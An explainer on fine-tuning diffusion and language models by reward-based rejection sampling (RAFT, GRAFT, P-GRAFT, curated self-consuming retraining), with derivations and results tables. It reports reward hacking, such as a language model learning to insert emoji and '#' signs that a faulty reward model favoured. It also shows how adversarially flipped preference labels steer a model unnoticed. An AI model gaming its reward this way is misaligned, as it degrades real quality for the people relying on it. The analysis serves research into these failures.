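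Suppose sample A has a reward of 2.0 and a bracket of 4, meaning the current model is about 55 times as likely to produce it as the original model was. Sample B has a reward of 1.8 and a bracket of 1. With β = 0.1, the adjusted rewards are 1.6 for A and 1.7 for B, so B ranks higher. In the first round, the current model is the original model, so the bracket is zero for every sample and the penalty doesn't affect the selection.

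The adjustment is harder to apply to images because the denoising loss only bounds a diffusion model's log p(x|c). The ranking depends on small differences between candidates, and the difference between two bounds may be too inaccurate to order them correctly.

The selected samples form an ordinary data set, so generation, scoring and training can run as separate jobs, and the generator and reward model need not be in memory at the same time. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs when they tried PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which RAFT could have used. They settled for a 3-billion-parameter model, which agreed with human choices on 75.8% of validation pairs, compared with 81.7% for the larger one.

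Because RAFT separates sampling from training, the samples can also come from a different model. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small language model with a starting reward of −1.23. Training on its own best samples raised the reward to 0.210, while training on the best samples from the stronger LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.739. The share of distinct word pairs in its responses fell from 0.237 to 0.221 with its own samples and to 0.229 with LLaMA's. For images, they suggest that Midjourney or carefully written prompts could supply better candidates. A model trained on a stronger generator's samples can improve more than its own samples would allow, so such a gain is not evidence about expert iteration.

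### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images at 256×256 pixels and then at 512×512, and version 1.5 produces poor images at the smaller size. Dong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability during later training. To restore the ability, they used RAFT to train a LoRA adapter, with an aesthetic predictor as the reward. The prompts were the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

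| Measure, on the training prompts | Original model | After RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 4.63 ± 0.44 | 6.14 ± 0.49 |
| CLIP score | 23.4 ± 4.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |

The CLIP score also rose, although it was not the reward, so the images matched their labels better as well as scoring higher on aesthetics. The two measures are not fully independent, since both rely on CLIP, and neither is a good test for duplicated limbs or fused objects. The narrower spread in CLIP scores could mean fewer outright failures, less variety, or both.

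The aesthetic score rose by 1.51, or 3.4 times its original spread. If the figures after ± are standard deviations across images and the scores are normally distributed, a single best-of-n search would need about 2,000 candidates per prompt to reach the same average. That would suggest the gain compounded over several rounds, but the scores may be far from normal. Dong and colleagues say the original model produces one good small image after many attempts, and when most images fail and a few succeed, a much smaller search can find scores far above the average.

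The improvement carried over to new prompts. Dong and colleagues generated images for the labels of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object, and report notably better pictures. The original model had scored 4.64 for aesthetics and 21.6 on CLIP on these prompts, about as weak as on the training labels. A fault that affects all small images is probably the easiest kind to fix for every prompt at once. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether RAFT could teach skills such as counting, where the correct image differs from prompt to prompt.

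RAFT training took 8.4 minutes on one Nvidia A40, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO, about 49 times as long. Black and colleagues, who found that DDPO outperformed filtering, counted scored images instead of running time. The ratio of running times also depends on when each run stops, but it is still good evidence that RAFT can quickly fix a simple, widespread fault. The repair is useful in practice because generating an image at 256×256 takes only 20% of the time needed at the original size, according to *An alternative of PPO towards alignment*, the RAFT team's post on LessWrong.

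The second image experiment used CLIP as the reward at 512×512. For the prompt "monet style cat", Stable Diffusion usually produced a scene in Monet's style but left out the cat. The team suggests in its post that this happened because cats are rare in Monet's work. Every sample picture from the fine-tuned model contains a cat. This shows that selection can turn an occasional success into a routine one for a prompt used in training, but not whether the model learned to combine styles and subjects more generally, or whether it now adds cats to Monet pictures that should not have them.

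### Retention in the language-model runs

Dong and colleagues give no best-of-K score for the original image model, so their diffusion results don't show how much of the gain from best-of-K search was kept after training. A rough estimate is possible from their language-model experiments, in which they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with different values of K on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human judgements of which response is more helpful or harmless. The last column below is calculated from their rewards.

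| K | Base model | Best-of-K before training | Final model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.772 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 80% |
| 32 | 0.772 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 57% |

For K = 8, the final model's reward rose by 1.371 out of a possible 1.708. For K = 32, it rose by 1.522 out of 2.658. Increasing K from 8 to 32 quadrupled the number of samples per prompt and raised the best-of-K reward by 0.95, but it raised the final model's reward by only 0.15, about a sixth as much.

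These figures cover a whole run, because they compare the final model with a search on the original one. A model that kept the full gain from each round's search would soon pass 100%, since the second search would start from a higher level. RAFT stopped improving well before all its rounds together had matched the gain from a single best-of-32 search.

Dong and colleagues measured the base and final models on held-out prompts but do not say which prompts the initial best-of-K rewards come from, so the prompts may not match. If rewards are normally distributed for each prompt, the values for K = 8 and K = 32 together imply a base mean of about 0.39, well below the measured 0.772. Either the distribution is not normal or the search used harder prompts. With a base mean of 0.39 for the search, retention would be about 66% for K = 8 and 50% for K = 32. The percentages are therefore uncertain,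 but retention is lower for K = 32 either way.

The same calculation gives 54% for a run with a sampling temperature of 0.7 and 66% for one with 0.85. These figures are harder to interpret because temperature changes the average reward even without selection. None of the percentages can be assumed to hold for Stable Diffusion, whose samples vary for different reasons and which trains with a different loss. The pattern is more likely to carry over, because the winners of a very large search depend more on luck with a particular sample, which is hard for a model to learn.

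### Stopping before the reward levels off

RAFT trains until the reward stops rising, on the assumption that the reward remains a good guide to quality. Dong and colleagues tested this assumption on language models with K = 16. They trained on scores from two weak reward models, one built on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the other on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They tracked the score of a stronger reward model with 3 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality.

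At first the training reward and the stronger model's score rose together. Later the stronger model's score fell while the training reward kept rising or stayed roughly level. This happened with both PPO and RAFT. With the GPT-2 reward, RAFT peaked much higher than PPO on both scores, but its stronger-model score then dropped considerably. The drop was smaller with the GPT-Neo reward, which agreed more closely with the stronger model.

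The decline typically began when the training reward rose more slowly or levelled off, so a developer who waits for the reward to stop rising may train for too long. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early. Choosing the right round requires a second measure that is not used to select images. Their proxy for quality was itself an imperfect reward model trained on the same kind of data, so quality may have peaked even earlier.

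In the film-review test, where models had to continue a review in a positive tone, those with a reward above 2 answered most prompts with nearly the same sentence of praise. Selecting for high reward favoured this repetition in text, but Dong and colleagues do not report a comparable test of over-optimisation for Stable Diffusion.

### Inspecting the selected samples

Dong and colleagues argue that separating generation from training helps protect against reward hacking, because a developer can examine the selected samples before the model is trained on them. In an early run, their reward model wrongly gave high scores to responses containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began putting both in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed the diversity of the selected data falling fast and cleaned or deleted the affected responses.

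The episode shows that inspection can work, but conditions were favourable because a text search finds every emoji and nobody needs to decide how many are too many. A statistic for the whole set revealed the problem, after the model's outputs had begun to collapse. The account gives no figures for how well the cleaned run did.

Many visual artifacts are harder to catch. Oversaturation is a matter of degree, and a repeated background can look normal in any one picture. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) describes such a case in reinforcement learning. For prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", cartoons are more likely than realistic photographs to earn a high reward, because the original training data mostly shows such scenes as cartoons. A model trained with DDPO may then produce only cartoons. Each image can fit its prompt well, so someone checking the winners one at a time would have no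 reason to reject any.

A better check compares the winners with all the candidates they came from. Suppose 10% of a model's images are cartoons and selection doubles the odds of a cartoon in each round. If training copies the winners exactly, the share rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% after four rounds. On their own, the first winners, 18% of them cartoons, would look like ordinary variety. Comparing them with the candidates, 10% of them cartoons, would reveal the shift in the first round if the sample is large enough and someone thinks to count cartoons. RAFT makes this comparison easy because it scores and stores the rejected images too. A person could look at every winner for the ten CIFAR-10 labels, but a large prompt set would require an automatic classifier for each suspected bias.

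Cleaning the data also leaves the reward model unchanged. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that RAFT appears no less vulnerable than earlier methods to inputs that fool the reward model, and that the severity of such errors still appears unbounded. How common a flaw can become is limited within one round, because choosing from K candidates can raise its share at most K-fold. With K = 32, a flaw in one image out of 10,000 can reach 0.32% of the winners, too few to show up reliably in a check of 100 images. If the model copies those winners exactly, the limit rises to about 10% after a second round, and after a third it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the flaw's share.

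## GRAFT and P-GRAFT: what one round of rejection sampling optimises

Choosing one image from several candidates changes the distribution of images by an exact formula, which also gives the limit on how fast a flaw can spread. Anil and colleagues use formulas of this kind to derive the target of GRAFT, their name for RAFT and its variants. M is the number of images generated per prompt and K is the number kept, so RAFT is the case K = 1.

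### The distribution of the winners

For a single prompt, let p(x) be the original model's distribution of images and F(r) the share of its images that score below r, so a score at the 90th percentile has F(r) = 0.9. The model generates M images and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

An image x wins if the other M − 1 images all score lower. Each does so with probability F(r(x)), independently of the others, so x wins with probability F(r(x))^(M−1). One image in M wins, so the average of this probability is 1/M. If ties never occur, the winners therefore follow the distribution

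q(x) = M·p(x)·F(r(x))^(M−1)

With M = 4, an image at the 90th percentile of reward is 2.9 times as common among the winners as in the model's ordinary output. A median image is half as common, and one at the 10th percentile is 250 times rarer. No image can be more than M times as common among the winners.

Anil and colleagues say in one place that best-of-M selection optimises M·log F(r), which implies an exponent of M. The correct exponent is M − 1. Their general formula gives M − 1 when K = 1, and their worked example with two images has log F(r), not 2·log F(r). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives n·F^(n−1) for best-of-n. An exponent of M would describe the best of M + 1 images, so the error makes little difference at M = 100.

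### The reshaped reward

The winners' distribution has the same form as the tilted distribution p(x)·exp(r(x)/α), with (M − 1)·log F(r(x)) in place of r(x)/α. A model that copied the winners perfectly would therefore strike the best balance between KL divergence from the original model and a different reward:

r̂(x) = α·(M − 1)·log F(r(x))

Only the ratio r̂/α matters, so raising M has the same effect as lowering α.

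The general result covers other selection rules. Let a(x) be the probability that the rule accepts image x, averaged over the other images that might be sampled with it. By Bayes' rule, the accepted images follow the distribution p(x)·a(x), rescaled to sum to one, so r̂(x)/α = log a(x). As long as the rule favours higher rewards, an image with a higher reward never has a lower r̂.

Any distribution q over images that p can produce is optimal for the reward α·log(q/p), so the equivalence does not show that selection optimises a good objective. The shape of r̂ is more informative. With M = 4, r̂/α rises by 4.8 between the 10th percentile and the median, but by only 0.3 between the 90th and the 99th. Best-of-M therefore mostly removes poor images and gives an image with an exceptional score little more weight than a very good one. Under an exponential tilt of the raw reward, an image's weight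 would keep growing exponentially with its score.

A developer can get the exponential tilt exactly by accepting each image with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward, but this wastes many images. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an image that scores 0.67 has a 3.7% chance of acceptance at α = 0.1 and a 0.14% chance at α = 0.05. Keeping a fixed number of images per prompt avoids this waste but changes the reward being optimised.

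For the top K of M, the acceptance probability is the chance that at most K − 1 of the other images score higher:

a(x) = Σ C(M−1, k)·F^(M−1−k)·(1 − F)^k, summed over k from 0 to K − 1

C(M−1, k) counts the ways to choose which k images score higher. When K is 10 and M is 100, selection is close to a simple cut-off. An image at the 95th percentile is selected 97% of the time, one at the 90th 46% of the time, and one at the 80th less than 1% of the time.

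### A KL penalty without likelihoods

A developer can directly penalise a language model for drifting from its original version, but a diffusion model's image probabilities are too hard to compute for this. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalises the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole denoising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between their distributions over final images.

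The model also cannot reach the optimum of the penalty on paths. Some starting noise leads to better images, so the optimal distribution over paths would start from that noise more often, but generation always draws its starting noise from an ordinary Gaussian.

Selection avoids both problems. The ratio of the winners' distribution to the original is M·F^(M−1), which depends only on an image's rank, so selection applies the penalty on images without computing a likelihood. Training then adds fresh noise to the winners and ignores the noise they came from, so the network learns to produce the winners' distribution from ordinary noise.

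The result describes the selected data, though, and the fine-tuned network may fit that data poorly. It also covers only one round, because a second round would measure drift from the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Training only the noisier steps

P-GRAFT, or partial GRAFT, fine-tunes the model for the early, noisy part of generation and uses the original model for the rest. The developer generates and scores complete images, but also saves each image's partly denoised state at a chosen handover point. If the finished image is accepted, its saved state goes into the training set. Training adds more noise to these states and covers only the noise levels above the handover point. At generation time, the fine-tuned model denoises to that point and the original model finishes the image. With a LoRA adapter, the developer can switch models by turning the adapter off.

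In P-GRAFT, the reshaped reward of a partly denoised state is the logarithm of the average acceptance probability of the images the original model would make from it. P-GRAFT has the same target as GRAFT if the state fully determines the final reward, and changes nothing if the state contains no information about the reward. Suppose half of the states lead to a correct image 70% of the time and the other half 30%, and the developer keeps every correct image. The better states then make up 70% of the training set. Even with perfect training, the share of correct images would rise only from 50% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas GRAFT could in principle reach 100%.

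In exchange, the learning problem may be easier. Anil and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance, the uncertainty about the final reward that remains at the handover, and bias, the error in what the network learns. They prove that this variance can only shrink as denoising proceeds. To measure it, they finished several samples from the same partly denoised state, both for Stable Diffusion 2 with VQAScore and for a molecule generator whose reward is 1 for a chemically stable molecule and 0 otherwise.

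| Denoising completed | Remaining variance, images | Remaining variance, molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0193 | 0.1341 |
| A quarter | 0.0080 | 0.1327 |
| Half | 0.0039 | 0.1312 |
| Three quarters | 0.0019 | 0.0848 |

For images, the first quarter of the steps determines 59% of the variance in reward, and the first three quarters determine 90%. If rewards are roughly normal, these are also the shares of the search gain that P-GRAFT could retain with perfect training. Switching back to the original model for the last quarter of the steps therefore loses little of this gain. For molecules, the first half of the steps determines almost none of the variance.

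The argument about bias relies on a theorem about the score function, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. A diffusion model in effect learns this function, which approaches −x, the score function of pure Gaussian noise, as the noise grows. Anil and colleagues noise the data as x_t = e^(−t)·x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2t))·z, where z is Gaussian noise, and add up the squared difference between the two score functions over time. By the theorem, the total after time t is at most e^(−2t)/(1 − e^(−2t)) times the total before it, which is 16% at t = 1.

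This shows that the noisy part of the problem is simple. But fine-tuning starts from a trained network that has already learned most of the score function, not from a Gaussian, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard the remaining correction is to learn.

The molecule experiment is a better test, because the training set contained only stable molecules and the ideal outcome is easy to calculate. Without an extra correction procedure, 84.00% of the original generator's molecules were stable. The ceilings below are calculated from that figure and the remaining variances, ignoring the removal of duplicates.

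| Method | Stable molecules with perfect training | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 100% | 87.13% |
| P-GRAFT, original model does the last half | 84.4% | 84.57% |
| P-GRAFT, original model does the last quarter | 89.9% | 88.36% |

P-GRAFT with the later handover came close to its ceiling, which was low. GRAFT had a high ceiling but fell far short of it, despite training on nine times as many batches of samples. Retention was 27% for P-GRAFT and 20% for GRAFT. The correction procedure raises the original model to 90.50%. With it, P-GRAFT reached 92.61% (22% retention) and GRAFT reached 90.76% (3% retention).

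The selection rule for molecules kept only one copy of each stable structure. When Anil and colleagues kept every copy, the generator still produced stable molecules, but only a small subset of those it could make before.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 2

For images, Anil and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 2 with VQAScore as the reward. In one experiment, they kept the top 10 of 100 images for each of the 1,600 prompts in GenAI-Bench. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) introduced this benchmark, whose prompts come from professional designers and cover scenes, attributes, counting, comparison and logic. In the other experiment, they kept the best of 4 images for each of 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench++, which tests combinations of objects and attributes. P-GRAFT switches from the fine-tuned model to the original one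 for the last quarter of the denoising steps. The scores below are VQAScores out of 100.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++, validation prompts | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.87 | 69.20 | 73.49 |
| SDXL | 69.69 | 72.98 | 73.90 |
| DDPO, trained on GenAI-Bench | 65.70 | 68.03 | 72.13 |
| GRAFT, trained on GenAI-Bench | 70.51 | 75.69 | 79.85 |
| P-GRAFT, trained on GenAI-Bench | 71.94 | 76.12 | 80.96 |
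| DDPO, trained on T2I-CompBench++ | 64.65 | 69.05 | 69.60 |
| GRAFT, trained on T2I-CompBench++ | 70.97 | 75.88 | 79.57 |
| P-GRAFT, trained on T2I-CompBench++ | 71.42 | 76.15 | 80.29 |

The improvement carried over to prompts outside the training set, so it was not memorisation. After training on GenAI-Bench, GRAFT gained 3.6 points on those prompts and more than 6 on each of the other two sets. On GenAI-Bench, a model trained on T2I-CompBench++ scored slightly higher than one trained on GenAI-Bench. Both models probably learned something general about drawing what a prompt mentions, or about drawing in a way that scores well on VQAScore.

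The scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities. GenEval normally uses an object detector, but Anil and colleagues scored its prompts with VQAScore instead, so every figure in the table comes from the reward model used for selection. They show sample images but report no human ratings or other independent measure, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-optimisation.

Other runs reversed P-GRAFT, with the original model starting each image and the fine-tuned model finishing it. These runs used the best of 100 images on GenAI-Bench, where the original model scored 66.32 in this set of tests.

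| Share of steps done by the fine-tuned model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 68.89 | 67.05 |
| Half | 70.97 | 68.05 |
| Three quarters | 71.79 | 70.20 |
| All (GRAFT) | 71.20 | 71.20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the early steps, which fits the variance measurements, because those steps determine most of the reward. P-GRAFT's small advantage over GRAFT (71.79 against 71.20) may come from easier learning, but it may also arise because P-GRAFT trains only on the noise levels it uses, so each level receives more updates if the total is the same. Changing the rank of the LoRA adapter between 4 and 10 made almost no difference.

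A handover may also limit some of the artifacts that selection favours. The original model still generates the fine texture, so training cannot degrade it. But composition takes shape early, so P-GRAFT would learn a repeated layout or background as readily as GRAFT.

### How many images to generate and keep

M and K determine how far the target moves from the original model. For best-of-M, the KL divergence is log M − (M − 1)/M for any reward model. For a strict cut-off, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the divergence as the logarithm of one over the share accepted. Top-K selection has a somewhat smaller divergence than that. The table lists these divergences alongside the search gain for normally distributed rewards and the measured improvement on GenAI-Bench.

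| Selection | KL divergence of target | Search gain, standard deviations | GRAFT, points gained | P-GRAFT (last half), points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Top 25 of 100 | about 1.2 | 1.26 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Top 10 of 100 | about 2.0 | 1.73 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

GRAFT gained 3.1 points with best-of-4 and 4.9 with best-of-100, so best-of-4 achieved most of the improvement with 1/25 as many generated images. Keeping 25 of 100 images instead of 1 of 4 selects the same share and gives the model 25 times as many training images, but it added only 0.6 points. With best-of-100, GRAFT gained about as much on the advanced prompts (5.1 points) as on the basic ones (4.8).

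On T2I-CompBench++, keeping the top 10 of 100 images per prompt raised GRAFT's score by 4.9 points, less than the 6.7 points from keeping the best of 4. The original model's score differs slightly between the two tests (69.76 and 69.20), so the conditions were not identical, but the difference is too small to explain the result. A developer with a large set of prompts has little reason to start with 100 images for each.

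### Retention on GenAI-Bench

Anil and colleagues do not report the mean VQAScore of the images they selected, so retention on Stable Diffusion cannot be computed exactly. It can be estimated roughly from the reward variance of 0.0193, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.9 points. If scores were normally distributed, the top 10 of 100 images would average 24 points above the original model's mean. GRAFT's gain of 3.6 points would then mean it retained 15%, and the best P-GRAFT model's gain of 5.1 points would mean it retained 21%. For best-of-4, the same calculation gives 22% for GRAFT and 28% for P-GRAFT with a handover halfway.

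These estimates are probably too low. VQAScore cannot exceed 100, so the best images for many prompts must bunch near the top, and the real search gain is smaller than the normal curve implies. If the selected images averaged only 80, retention would be 28% for GRAFT and 39% for P-GRAFT. If they averaged 100, it would be 11% and 15%. Under any of these assumptions, most of the search gain was lost, even on the training prompts. The handover caused little of the loss, because P-GRAFT could have kept about 90% of the gain with perfect training.

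### Why DDPO failed here

DDPO outperformed filtering in Black and colleagues' experiments but lowered most scores in the GRAFT experiments. Lack of compute does not explain the difference, because DDPO used 16,000 generated images and 100,000 gradient calculations, while the best-of-4 version of GRAFT raised the model's GenAI-Bench score with 6,400 images and 2,000 gradient calculations.

Anil and colleagues blame the number of prompts. Black and colleagues had used at most 400, and DDPO becomes unstable with many more. Deng and colleagues found the same instability on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 45 prompts, DDPO raised the score from HPSv2, a version of the HPS reward model, from 0.286 to 0.340. With more than 100,000 prompts, the score on training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246, and some of the images were meaningless noise.

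One likely reason is that a reward is hard to interpret without knowing the typical reward for that prompt. Each GenAI-Bench prompt came up only about ten times in the whole DDPO run, too few to estimate its average reward well, so a mediocre image for an easy prompt could look like a success. GRAFT compares only images generated for the same prompt. But when Anil and colleagues added a running average of the reward for each prompt and a KL penalty to DDPO, training became smooth, yet the reward still rose only modestly.

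Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, got good results from DDPO on the same base model. On unseen prompts from T2I-CompBench, the predecessor of T2I-CompBench++, DDPO raised the colour score from 0.507 to 0.682 and the counting score from 0.458 to 0.510. GORS, which fine-tunes on high-reward images, scored 0.660 and 0.484. Gupta and colleagues treated each skill as a separate task with its own reward, and they trained the whole network after finding LoRA unsatisfactory.

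Anil and colleagues used LoRA throughout. They also tried PRDP, Deng and colleagues' method, and saw no significant improvement, although it had worked on more than 100,000 prompts with full fine-tuning. They suggest LoRA as a possible cause. DDPO therefore probably failed because of the combination of LoRA and a large, mixed set of prompts, so its failure is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. GRAFT did improve results under those conditions, which is a practical advantage for anyone who cannot train the whole network.

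### Better alignment, worse FID in page layouts

Anil and colleagues measured drift from real data in a different task, page layout generation. Their model places text blocks, figures and other elements on a page, and the reward is higher when the elements line up. They generated 20 batches of 32,768 layouts, kept the higher-reward half of each, and measured FID against real pages from PubLayNet, a collection of document layouts. Lower is better in every column.

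| Model | Misalignment | Misalignment, element types given | FID | FID, element types given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.088 | 8.32 | 4.08 |
| GRAFT | 0.064 | 0.068 | 10.68 | 5.04 |
| P-GRAFT, last half | 0.071 | 0.072 | 9.24 | 4.55 |
| P-GRAFT, last quarter | 0.053 | 0.064 | 9.91 | 4.67 |

Every fine-tuned model produced better-aligned pages that were less like real ones. Some loss of realism is unavoidable, because real pages are not perfectly aligned and any model that favours alignment must move away from them. But P-GRAFT with the later handover achieved better alignment and a lower FID than GRAFT, whether or not the element types were given, so part of GRAFT's rise in FID must come from errors in learning rather than from the reward.

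## What many rounds of selection converge to: retraining on curated images

GRAFT's formulas describe a single round of selection. In later rounds, the candidates come from a model that selection has already changed, so the effects compound. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of repeating this process indefinitely. The paper is concerned more with models trained on images from the web than with a developer's training loop. For example, Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers users four versions of each picture, and the ones they choose to enlarge go into JourneyDB, a data set on which later models can train. The mathematics is the same when a reward model selects the images.

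### The K-choice model

For each selection, the current model generates K images, and one of them wins at random with probability

P(image k wins) = exp(r(x_k)) / Σ exp(r(x_j)), summed over the K images

With two images, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike best-of-n, it sometimes selects a lower-scoring image, and how often depends on the scale of the reward. An image whose reward is 0.5 higher than the other's is selected 62% of the time, and one whose reward is 5 higher is selected 99% of the time.

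The next model trains only on the winners. Ferbach and colleagues assume that it reproduces their distribution exactly, which gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·H(x)

Here p_t is the model after t rounds, and H(x) is K times the average probability that x wins against K − 1 other images from p_t. H can never exceed K. As K grows, the sum in the denominator settles near K times its average, and H(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the model's average of exp(r). Each round then multiplies the distribution by exp(r) and rescales it, so after t rounds

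p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x)·exp(t·r(x))

This is a tilted distribution with temperature 1/t. It maximises average reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the original model. The loop contains no explicit KL penalty, but it behaves as if it had one whose weight falls with every round, to 1/2 after the second round and 1/10 after the tenth.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution of generated images converges to the highest-reward images that the first model could generate, in the same relative proportions as in that model. The proof requires the first model to have a positive probability of generating one of these images. If only one exact image reaches the maximum reward, the distribution narrows towards it without ever reaching it. If each model exactly copies the distribution of its training images, no number of rounds can produce an image that the first model would never make. A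 real network generalises from its training images, so it may produce such images, but the theory does not predict when.

### Why later rounds gain less

Selection needs differences in reward to work on. Ferbach and colleagues prove that one round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max)

where Var is the variance under the current model and r_max is the highest reward available. In the large-K limit the gain is the variance divided by the mean, because the average of w = exp(r) under the reweighted distribution is E[w²]/E[w], or E[w] + Var(w)/E[w]. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend this large-K result to people with different tastes by averaging exp(r) over those tastes. For finite K, they prove only that the model's average on this measure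 never falls from one round to the next. With a single fixed reward, the average of exp(r) cannot rise above exp(r_max), so the variances of all the rounds must add up to a finite number. The variance therefore shrinks to zero, and the gains shrink with it.

If each new model copies the selected images perfectly, t rounds of best-of-n give the same distribution as one round of best-of-n^t. This identity, which *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses to train language models, determines the size of each round's gain. Let F be the share of the original model's images that score below some value. The best of four images scores below that value only if all four do, which has probability F⁴. If the new model copies those winners perfectly, the best of four of its images scores below the value with probability (F⁴)⁴, or F¹⁶, which is also the probability for the best of 16 images from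 the original model.

The table applies this to normally distributed rewards, measured in standard deviations of the original model's rewards for one prompt.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single search | Mean reward | Gain from this round | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.58 | 3.17 |
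| 4 | best of 256 | 2.83 | 0.48 | 4.55 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 3.25 | 0.42 | 5.93 |

The fifth round gains about 40% as much reward as the first, even when training works correctly, because each round narrows the spread of rewards available to the next search. The spread falls from 1 to 0.70 after one round and 0.54 after two. Each extra round also moves the model about 1.4 further from the original in KL divergence, so the reward gained per unit of KL keeps falling. The loop still takes much less compute than the equivalent search, since three rounds need 12 images per prompt instead of 64, plus the training.

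These diminishing returns depend on how selection works. Under the K-choice model with large K, if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean reward would rise by exactly 1 every round, because multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r) shifts its mean by its variance and leaves its spread unchanged. The gains would shrink only near a maximum reward, which a normal distribution does not have. The model would also drift from the original much faster, with a KL divergence of t²/2 after t rounds, which is 0.5 after one round and 12.5 after five.

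With K = 8, two perfect rounds of RAFT would have matched best-of-64, but Dong and colleagues' language model never matched even best-of-8. The shrinking spread of rewards cannot explain such an early plateau, so the more likely cause is that training copied the highest-reward samples imperfectly.

### How quickly a favoured flaw spreads

The same equations describe how an artifact spreads when the reward model favours it. If 2% of a model's images have oversaturated colours, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than otherwise similar images, then in the large-K limit each round multiplies the odds of oversaturation by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Over ten rounds, the odds grow from 0.02/0.98 by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

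| Round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images with the flaw | 2% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 20% | 53% | 75% | 97% |

In a sample of 100 images, the first round would add only about one oversaturated image.

This calculation assumes that the model reproduces the selected images exactly, that K is large, that the reward model never changes, and that training uses no reference data. It also assumes that the flaw is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward. If oversaturated images also tended to have worse composition, their overall advantage would be smaller and they would spread more slowly. They would also spread much more slowly if K were small. If the images differ in reward only through the flaw, choosing between two candidates at a time raises the share of flawed images to 16% after ten rounds instead of 75%.

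H depends only on an image's reward, so two images with equal rewards always keep the same relative frequency. A flaw that doesn't affect the reward therefore stays at 2% if it is equally common at every reward level. In practice its share drifts a little because each round trains on a finite sample. With 2,500 winners, chance alone moves a 2% share by about 0.3 percentage points in one round and 0.9 over ten. Such a flaw can also spread if it tends to appear alongside something that raises the reward. For example, a background that doesn't affect the reward would become more common if the model mostly generated it behind well-composed subjects.

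### When higher reward stops meaning higher quality

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when some of the people choosing images want to spoil the model, for example because a company pays them to pick unpopular images on a rival's platform. The paper's bounds on the change in average reward contain the variance of exp(r), weighted by the share of honest choices. They also contain the covariance between exp(r) and the exponential of the reward that the malicious users follow, weighted by the share of malicious choices. The true reward still rises if this covariance is positive, but it can fall if the covariance is negative.

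A faulty reward model raises the same problem without any malice. Let u(x) be an image's true quality and r(x) the score used for selection. In the large-K limit, one round changes average quality by

Cov(u, exp(r)) / average of exp(r)

Selection improves quality as long as, among the images the model currently makes, the better ones tend to get higher rewards. This can be true in early rounds and false later, because selection changes the mix of images the model makes. Suppose that for some prompt, 68% of a model's images are poor, with a reward and quality of 0; 30% are good, with a reward and quality of 1; and 2% are garish, with a reward of 1.5 and a quality of 0.3.

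| Round | Garish images | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 44% | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.45 | 0.36 |

At first, selection mostly replaces poor images with good ones, and quality rises with reward. By the third round, few poor images remain, and selection mostly replaces good images with garish ones. Reward continues to rise, but quality falls almost to its starting level. Dong and colleagues' language models showed the same pattern. The example shows that this pattern can occur even when the reward model stays the same and training works correctly.

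Wei and Zhang tested sabotaged selection on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Each round generated 50,000 images and kept 25,000. The simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. When the choices were honest, the model made more and more airplanes. When an algorithm chose which 20% of the preference labels to reverse, the model came to generate mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes. Reversing 20% of the labels at random did less harm, though the results varied widely between runs. The comparison suggests that a reward model's systematic errors matter more than its overall error rate. The images did not look noticeably worse under either honest or sabotaged selection, so a check of image quality would not have revealed the attack.

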